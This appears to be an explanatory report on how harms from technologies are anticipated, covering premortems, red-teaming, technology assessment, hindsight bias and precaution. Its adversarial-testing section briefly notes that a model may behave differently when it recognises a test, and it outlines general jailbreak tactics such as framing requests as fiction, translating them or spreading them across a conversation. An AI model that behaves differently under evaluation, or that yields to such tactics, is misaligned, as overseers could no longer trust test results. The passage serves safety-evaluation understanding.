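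The diagrams also leave out most of the physical layout, including which parts are close together, and how a fire would spread. For the lock, the fourth step would lead the analyst to ask why the bolt might not move on command. But the diagram would not show that the battery sits beside the bolt and could heat it, so someone would still have to look at the lock itself.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) uses both FMEA and STPA to look for social and ethical risks in the development of an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. Searching only for broken parts would miss some of these risks, because a picture generator can work as its developers intended and still produce a convincing fake photograph of a real person.

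### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team with no design yet can hold a premortem, an exercise in which its members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. The American psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out Klein's procedure:

1. The leader explains the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed spectacularly.
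3. Each person, working alone, writes down every possible reason, including reasons they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention.
4. The members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The exercise takes about an hour. In *The Pre-Mortem*, an adaptation by the US National Weather Service, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so embarrassing that the team members are no longer speaking to each other.

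In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for military planners. During the premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers then revealed a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the project adopted it. The exercise is appealing partly because it gives people permission to dissent.

The 30% figure that advocates often quote for the technique comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, the researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened. They didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so adding three bad reasons to a list of ten would have counted as the same gain. Klein nevertheless cited the paper as showing a better ability to "correctly identify reasons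 for future outcomes", and advocates often say that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper on helping patients to stop smoking, repeats the error by describing the result as a 30% gain in accuracy.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. They also regained the most confidence after suggesting solutions. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar loss of confidence among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. A premortem lowered confidence more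 than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. Another experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

Losing confidence is useful only if people had too much, and it doesn't mean they have found the real danger. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, came closer to testing whether premortems help people find real dangers. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so an expert panel could check whether the teams spotted the serious problems that the original planners had missed. Teams that used a premortem did better at this than teams that brainstormed, and they found more risks that the panel judged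 both creative and plausible. This is the best evidence that premortems help find harms, but it comes from about 20 teams and a single scenario.

Premortems have had mixed results when compared with other structured exercises. In field exercises, 52 Army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military review, and they took no longer to plan. But when 72 people evaluated their own groups' plans for an engineering task, a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than imagining the worst case. In a third experiment, where 82 people evaluated an unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more reasons.

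The exercise may also encourage people to blame others. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set themselves goals for their health or for solving anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they also attributed more of the failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals with personal goals, so a team reviewing a product might behave differently. If it behaved the same way, it might blame customers for misusing the product and leave the design unchanged.

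Officials also worry that a list of reasons for failure could leak. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that a leak could undermine support for a strategy, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may have made people more candid, but without a record nobody can later check whether the team acted on a warning.

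A premortem can only draw on what its participants know, and they usually want to know why their project might fail. But a product can sell well and still injure people who never bought it, so a team looking for downsides would do better to imagine that the product has succeeded and a newspaper is reporting the damage.

### Attacking the finished system

A tester who puts the electronic lock in an oven will discover that the bolt jams, even without knowing why. Adversarial testing, which many people in computing call red-teaming, applies this idea to complicated systems. Testers try to make the system do harm, and they need a working version of it but very little knowledge of how it works. That makes the method attractive for large AI models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that developers cannot read like a blueprint.

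Chatbot testers might start with a specific harm, such as the chatbot giving instructions for making a poison. They ask for the instructions directly, then disguise the request as fiction, translate it, or spread it over a long conversation. They record every attempt that works, the developers try to block it, and the testers start again. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which none of the methods done on paper can do.

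Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also test for dangerous capabilities before release. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could carry out AI research with little supervision. A lab sets tasks that require each ability and decides what level of performance would call for stronger safeguards. It then gives the model tools and several attempts at the tasks, and may compare the results with those of human experts. Labs publish many of the results in documents called system cards.

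Testing what a model can do is different from testing which requests it refuses. A model might refuse 500 requests to break into a computer and still be very good at it. Anyone who found a way around the refusals, or stole the model and retrained it, could then use that ability. So testers sometimes use a version of the model trained not to refuse.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none works, they can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 successes, and a single attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes that the public's attempts resemble the testers', but a determined attacker will look for something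 the testers didn't try.

Capability tests have a similar weakness. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may only have had poor instructions or too little time. After release, people may also connect the model to new tools that let it do much more. And a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

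Testing a model alone also leaves out what happens when people use it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% the interaction between users and output (some measures counted in more than one group). Most of the papers proposing these measures date from 2017 to 2023 and concern ethical principles, so they offer little evidence about today's tests for dangerous capabilities. Many of the measures also came without guidance on what score should count as unacceptable, so their scores give a developer no basis for deciding whether to release the system.

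## How are effects on society explored in advance?

An electronic door lock can harm tenants even when every part of it works. If it records every opening, a landlord could use the record to learn when a tenant spends the night elsewhere. The landlord could also cancel the code of a tenant who is late with the rent. An FMEA table has no row for either harm, and STPA would reveal them only if the analysts had listed loss of privacy or loss of a home among the losses to prevent. Other harms appear only when many people use a product. One flat let to tourists changes little, but if remote-controlled locks make it easy for every owner on the street to do the same, residents may struggle to find a home there.

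The same technical flaw can also do different damage in different settings, so an engineer who studies only the model can't tell which harm to expect. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked people to imagine an AI model too simple to handle unusual cases. When the model diagnosed patients, 80% of respondents expected damage to the patient's health. When it screened job applicants, the most common answer, at 47%, was that the applicant would lose a service or benefit.

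### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually to advise a legislature or the public. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this purpose in 1972. Members had complained that they relied for advice on government officials and on the scientists who would spend the money if Congress approved a programme. The founding law required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

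Most studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with a request from the chair and the senior opposition member of a congressional committee. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether both parties were interested, and a board of politicians decided whether to proceed. The staff then assembled a panel of experts and stakeholders, who met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. After outside experts had reviewed the report, the board decided whether to release it. According to the OTA's *The Assessment Process*, a full study took one to two years, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

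The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out policy options in its reports and left Congress to choose among them. Its panels didn't have to agree on the options. In one health study, OTA noted that several panel members objected strenuously to some of those it had included.

The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. This made it harder for one party to control the office, but it also limited the director's freedom. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that a director named Peterson tried to set a broad agenda of his own, including a study of how technology affects inflation and employment. Board members resented this, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests.

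Equal numbers didn't prevent accusations of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked an OTA paper on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Heritage accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, and cited experts who questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons chose three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage nevertheless judged OTA's quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

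Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995, during a wider Republican effort to shrink government, and the office closed on 29 September. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, argued that other agencies did much the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Critics also complained that its reports often came out after Congress had decided. Some members tried to save most of the staff by moving them to Congress's general research service on a budget about a third smaller, but the plan failed.

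The Congressional Research Service thinks that the older complaints, including complaints of bias, probably contributed to the closure. This is weak evidence that Congress punished OTA for unwelcome findings, since the office survived for 11 years after the missile dispute and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in its last full year.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it. Instead, it has turned to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, then set up a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes a GAO process much like OTA's, with expert groups, workshops and outside review.

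In late October 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, but that the bill doesn't specify any funding. The deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, but two weeks is too short to convene a panel several times or study how people use a technology, so the office would also need a separate, slower process for full assessments.

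### Anticipatory governance

The US Office of Technology Assessment mostly consulted experts and organised interest groups, and advised politicians. Anticipatory governance also involves ordinary citizens, and tries to influence researchers while they are still deciding what to make. It combines foresight (exploring possible futures), engagement (involving the public) and integration (putting social scientists in laboratories).

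The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University developed the approach for nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. The centre's director explains in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) that the US National Science Foundation first planned to spend about $13 million on a single centre. It then split the money between two universities and gave Arizona State $6.2 million for five years. The centre dropped two of its four planned research themes, one of which was environmental health and safety.

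The centre's staff practised foresight by writing short scenes about possible products, which nanotechnology researchers checked for technical mistakes. The staff also ran workshops with research teams, including one that was designing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before a patient had symptoms. Without a workshop, the engineers might not have discussed what a healthy person should do with the result, or whether an insurer should see it. Guston reports that the workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work.

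To engage the public, the centre held a National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, in which groups of ordinary people at six US sites discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston concludes that lay people can make discerning judgements about a technology that is still emerging. He acknowledges concerns about the quality of the online sessions and about how much such an exercise demands of citizens. The centre also ran monthly science cafés in Phoenix, which each drew 40 to 50 people and paired a scientist or engineer with a social scientist or humanities scholar.

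For integration, the centre trained ten doctoral students to work alongside scientists in 20 laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students were supposed to observe the researchers and discuss their decisions with them. Guston reports that, typically, scientists became more aware of the social side of their choices, laboratory practice changed, and contact continued after the study.

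These results show that such collaboration is possible, but not how much it achieves. Guston doesn't say how many of the 20 laboratories changed a decision, or whether similar laboratories without a visitor changed just as much. He also led the centre whose work he was describing. His clearest example of a changed research decision, the diagnostic device, came from a scenario workshop, not from one of the 20 placements.

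Scientists may also choose to discuss the issues closest to them. In a related project, a team met a laboratory group five times over a semester to discuss ethics. The group spent most of that time on the treatment of its research animals, which were mostly primates. That is a serious subject, but it concerns how the group does its research, so discussing it reveals little about what other people might do with the results.

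### Making researchers consider the effects

Requiring researchers to write about the possible effects of their work is cheaper than placing a social scientist in every laboratory. Computer scientists seldom write about these effects unprompted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors who thought this didn't apply to their work could say so.

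Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements and found that they differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. The topics ranged from bias and privacy to jobs and the environment. Authors could meet the requirement with two vague sentences, without thinking carefully about misuse. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all of that year's papers, concluded that such a requirement needs clearer guidance, better incentives and more open discussion.

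In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist. They wanted to encourage good practice more generally, so the checklist also covered research ethics and whether others could reproduce the results. One question asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, and they could answer no if they gave a reason. A checklist comes with guidance and is easier to complete than a statement, but it is easier to fill in without much thought. Both requirements also came late, because researchers have usually finished the work by the time they submit a paper.

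Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires applicants to participating grant programmes to describe, before the research begins, the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and may ask for changes, and the researchers can't receive the money until they have completed the review.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme in its first year. The panel most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse people in research plans, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. Because the sample was small, the true share whose designs were influenced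 could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

This is better evidence that plans changed than the NeurIPS statements provide. Still, the researchers were judging their own projects, and nobody tested whether the changes made those projects less harmful. The review also applies only to research that needs the grant, so a company using its own money could avoid it.

### Tools that suggest harms

A small AI team may have neither a review panel nor a social scientist. Researchers have built tools that help such teams list possible harms by looking at either past incidents or the groups a product might affect.

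*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents. It looks for similar wording and for shared features, such as the type of technology and its intended users. It then shows the five most relevant incidents, and a language model suggests how something similar could happen with the new product and how to prevent it. For an email marketing service, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A search based only on wording found a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge, which is much less useful to an email company.

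Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose between incidents found by RiskLens and by the simpler search.

| Version of RiskLens | Comparisons | Share won by RiskLens |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 246 | 86.2% |
| Original version, tested on later products | 150 | 85.3% |
| Version with 13 more features, suggested by users' comments | 245 | 91.4% |

GPT-4o had also scored the examples used to train RiskLens, so the tool may have won partly by learning to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of 50 sampled comparisons, which is somewhat reassuring, although the rater was one of the tool's developers. The judging criteria also changed before the last test, so the rise to 91.4% doesn't necessarily mean the recommendations improved.

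In a separate study, 21 people planned how to assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. But the study had no control group, so spending more time on the plans without RiskLens might have helped just as much.

Past incidents are a poor guide to a new kind of product, so ECHO, the method behind the diagnosis and hiring example, starts from five common kinds of bias in AI systems, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. A language model suggests which groups might be affected and drafts a short scenario for each combination of group and bias. People and a language model then pick the most likely harms from a list. The result is a table that a team can use before it has built anything.

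Tantalaki and colleagues tested ECHO on 40 scenarios with 251 students and ChatGPT-4. They compared the answers for four groups in each of two fields, including patients or applicants, developers, and the organisation using the system. Only one of these eight cases showed strong evidence that the expected harms depended on the type of bias, and four others met only a looser statistical standard. Some students chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence.

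Most of the students had no professional experience of medicine or recruitment, so their answers are lay opinions about what might go wrong. The test also left out harms to society as a whole, such as deeper inequality or environmental damage, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. Neither ECHO nor RiskLens has been tested in the most useful way, which would be to list a product's possible harms before release and check years later which ones occurred.

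### Is it worth imagining unlikely futures?

Every method here requires people to spend time on events that may never happen. In 2007 the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised what he called speculative ethics for treating unlikely futures as if they had already arrived. A writer might say, "If brain implants let employers read workers' thoughts, then we must decide who owns a thought." Readers start debating who owns thoughts, forget that the implants don't exist, and give less attention to the software that employers already use to monitor staff.

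Such scenarios can also be much less likely than they sound. If one requires a chain of five developments, each with a 60% chance, it has only about an 8% chance overall.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, rather than choose topics by how likely they are to arise. That may include work on an unlikely future that would be very bad. An 8% chance of a permanent disaster surely deserves a workshop, though the same chance of a minor nuisance may not.

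Guston, by contrast, says the aim is to be prepared, not to predict. His centre explored several plausible futures so that people could discuss them and build the capacity to respond. A scenario can help people do this even if it never happens.

Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, agrees that people should be prepared but argues that this requires no knowledge of the future. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant because they know that such accidents can happen in the world as it is. Nordmann also argues that focusing too much on the future can distract people from the present. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected the latest scientific advances to determine the future of energy.

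Nordmann also thinks judging a distant future by today's values is paternalistic, because people who grow up with a technology may see it differently. He would keep the imaginative scenarios but treat them as proposals that people can like or dislike, without suggesting that they will happen. Guston has replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices.

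Nordmann's advice works well for harms that resemble familiar ones. A landlord who misuses a lock's records is much like one who misuses a spare key, and the lock's maker can prepare for that without imagining a new society. The advice is less helpful for a risk like mirror bacteria, because there is no earlier accident to learn from and the first one might be irreversible.

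## How good is foresight, and what do false alarms cost?

Looking for harms early is worthwhile only if the people who look are right often enough, and if acting on their false alarms doesn't do too much damage. Both are hard to measure. Anyone who checks an old warning already knows what happened next, and hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the chances of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported an ending as fact. Each group got a different ending, so three of them read something false. On average, the first group gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while students who had read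 that the British won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students rated an ending as more likely when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An investigator who knows that a bridge collapsed may likewise pick out the one memo about its bolts from a file of 300 memos about other worries. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

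Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025. Both of the failed studies also examined depressive symptoms and describe their results in almost the same words, so they may share the same data. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who now think researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite evidence of it in medical diagnosis, accounting and judgements of negligence, so there is much less doubt about whether the bias exists than about how large it is.

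Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs report that asking people what else could have caused the outcome does help. A forecast written down beforehand is better still, especially if the forecasts that turned out wrong have also survived.

### Warnings that people ignored

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. The first volume (2001) has 14 case studies, and its editors asked each author when the first credible warning appeared and what the authorities then did, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. The cases include radiation, with the first reports of injury in 1896, and asbestos, with the first credible warning in 1898.

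For the 2013 volume, the editors chose topics with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists. They approached authors who had already studied a case extensively, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

Working backwards from known harms can show that people foresaw some of them, but it can't show how often warnings are right. A historian who starts with asbestos will find somebody who warned about it, but will miss people of the same period who warned about things that proved harmless.

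Leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases, because early warnings described the harm in some detail. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped its new engines from knocking. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, traces what followed. The later dates come from the Library of Congress (2022) and Our World in Data.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1922 | A chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warns the US Public Health Service that lead dust will probably linger in busy streets |
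| 1924 | Workers who make the additive hallucinate, and several die |
| 1925 | The Public Health Service holds a one-day conference, and the manufacturer suspends sales |
| 1926 | An expert committee finds "no good grounds" for a ban |
| 1970s | Many countries begin to phase out leaded petrol |
| 1986 | Japan becomes the first country to ban it completely |
| 1996 | The United States and Germany finish phasing it out |
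| 2021 | Algeria becomes the last country to ban it |

The first serious action came about 50 years after Clark's warning, and the last ban 99 years after it. At the 1925 conference, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted the delay, saying that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

Officials in 1925 had good reasons for suspicion but no measurements of harm to the public. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage or factory workers. Its members wrote that longer exposure might still reveal poisoning, and they urged the government to keep investigating. Their caution was reasonable, but it depended on that further investigation. The Public Health Service never carried it out, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the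 additive paid for all the research on it.

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, argued at the conference that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of public use would already have poisoned some people. This is an early version of the argument that people learn about safety through use. It fails when a harm builds up slowly and nobody is measuring it.

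### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the agency's first volume invited industry representatives to submit cases of precaution that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most of these claims came from a few critics of regulation.

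A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
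| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. They count four false alarms in 88 cases, but that doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. Among the 32 cases whose risks they judged either real or false, an eighth were false alarms. If the 32 undecided cases are included, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 56%, depending on how those cases turn out. The undecided case about mobile phones already looks weaker, because a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably don't cause brain cancer.

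The requirement that a regulator acted also leaves out some harmful mistakes. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. No government withdrew the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner don't count the scare as a false alarm. But vaccination rates in Britain fell, and parents who refused the vaccine left their children unprotected against these diseases to avoid a harm that wasn't real.

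In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the criteria for calling a risk real allowed Hansen and his co-authors to apply that label where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He adds that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up. The 28 "real" risks include some that few scientists dispute, such as global warming and lung cancer from passive smoking, but also the flavouring MSG, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe.

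The European Environment Agency was not a neutral publisher. Its page for the report says the project shows how costly "the misuse or neglect of the precautionary principle" can be, and the report's acknowledgements list Hansen as a member of the editorial team. But Hansen and colleagues had already published the count in a journal in 2007, so the agency's views probably influenced the chapter's conclusions more than its numbers. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

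Their review does show that critics of regulation have used the term "false alarm" carelessly. It doesn't establish how often precaution is a mistake.

### A numerical forecast of reactor accidents

Numerical forecasts are easier to check. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had withheld an earlier study of reactor accidents, wanted to convince the public that such accidents were very unlikely. It paid for a three-year, $3 million study, WASH-1400, which used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor's core would melt. The study, published in 1975, put the rate at about once in 20,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so with 100 reactors, a core would melt about once in 200 years.

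Critics objected that the analysts had too little data to be so sure. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the safety work, asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee praised the method but said the margins of error were "greatly understated", and it could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the commission's historian Tom Wellock, the reviewers also criticised the executive summary for its "soothing tones". The commission disowned the summary, and its staff became wary of the whole approach.

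Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency supply. About half the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk. (Hansen and Tickner mistakenly write that its estimates ignored human error.) The accident therefore supported the study's account of how a core might melt, and investigators called for more analysis of the same kind.

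But the accident did not fit well with the headline estimate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown that early. The table compares the estimate with the later record, leaving out a few accidents in small or early reactors.

| Record | Reactor-years (approximate) | Melted cores expected | Melted cores |
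|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States, to 2025 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, to 2025 | 20,000 | 1 | 5, in 3 accidents |

The American record to 2025 is compatible with the estimate, which implies about a 22% chance of at least one melted core over that period. The world record fits less well, because the estimate implies about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because WASH-1400 covered only American designs and so excluded the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. Three of the five melted cores were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami cut off their cooling in 2011. This is the same shared-cause problem as with the backup pumps described earlier, but affecting whole reactors.

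A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, argued from the operating record that the report's estimate of how often reactor cores melt could be too low by a factor of four at most. The world record now suggests a factor of three if each accident counts once, and five if each melted reactor is counted separately. That is a serious error for anybody planning a large nuclear programme. Still, the commission's contractor in the 1960s had put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 100 million a year or less, and reactor cores have melted about once in 4,000 reactor-years. Not every melted core leads to a catastrophe, but WASH-1400 was still a far better guide than the contractor's figure.

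Some forecasts fail because nobody knows about an important mechanism, such as the lithium-7 reaction that raised Castle Bravo's yield from the expected 6 megatons to 15. Nielsen puts the excess alone at about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. Doubling the estimate to be safe would have given only 12 megatons, and more careful arithmetic would not have helped because the calculation left out the reaction.

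Unknown mechanisms can also produce false alarms. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the process that caused the cancer doesn't seem to occur in people. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this at the time, so requiring the label was reasonable even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

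### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Since both kinds of mistake are unavoidable, a decision-maker has to compare their costs. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and that the harm will happen with probability p if nobody acts. The precaution saves pL on average, so it pays if:

pL > C, or p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 50, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 2%. At exactly 2%, 49 of 50 such warnings would be false, and acting on all of them would still break even. Calling the policy hysterical because of the 49 false alarms would ignore the loss it prevented in the other case.

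The threshold rises quickly if the precaution works only partly or has hidden costs.

| Situation | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | Share that can be false at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 50 | 2% | 49 in 50 |
| The precaution prevents only half the loss | 1 | 25 | 4% | 24 in 25 |
| Forgone benefits raise the cost to 5 | 5 | 50 | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| Both | 5 | 25 | 20% | 4 in 5 |

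Forgone benefits are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an invoice. The mechanical override for the jamming door lock would have cost $600,000. If the maker expected a fatal fire to cost it $60 million, it should have fitted the override if the risk of such a fire was above 1%. But if the two-month delay also lost it $2.4 million in profit, the total cost would be $3 million, and the risk would have to be above 5% to justify the override.

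The economist Talbot Page applied this reasoning to environmental hazards in 1978. According to the National Academies, he argued that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefits, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action. The National Academies add that strict precaution protects people only under certain conditions, including that it doesn't use up resources needed elsewhere and that removing the hazard creates no significant new risk.

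The rule also needs a credible estimate of p, which is often missing. If the threshold is 2% and informed estimates range from 0.2% to 20%, the rule can't settle whether to act. If L is large enough, the rule appears to justify acting on almost any frightening story, so anyone who wants to stop a technology can win the argument by imagining a bigger disaster, unless others insist on evidence for p.

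### What too much caution has cost

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

This was a defensible gamble under the C/L rule. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that the 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine programme could prevent the whole loss from a similar pandemic, a chance of only about 3.5% that one would occur was enough to justify its cost. But no pandemic came. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause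 paralysis. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths, including some among unvaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The final bill was roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to almost 6%, without counting any harm that the government didn't compensate.

Buying the vaccine was easier to justify than giving it to everybody at once. One member of the official advisory committee had suggested storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the minutes record no real discussion of the idea. Two studies, one on volunteers in England, then suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. Storing the vaccine would have cost almost as much without putting anybody at risk from side effects.

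Hansen and Tickner argue that even mistaken precautions can bring benefits. The swine flu programme led to a national system for monitoring disease, and the saccharin label encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. These benefits were real, but a government can pay for disease monitoring without vaccinating 40 million people against a threat that does not materialise.

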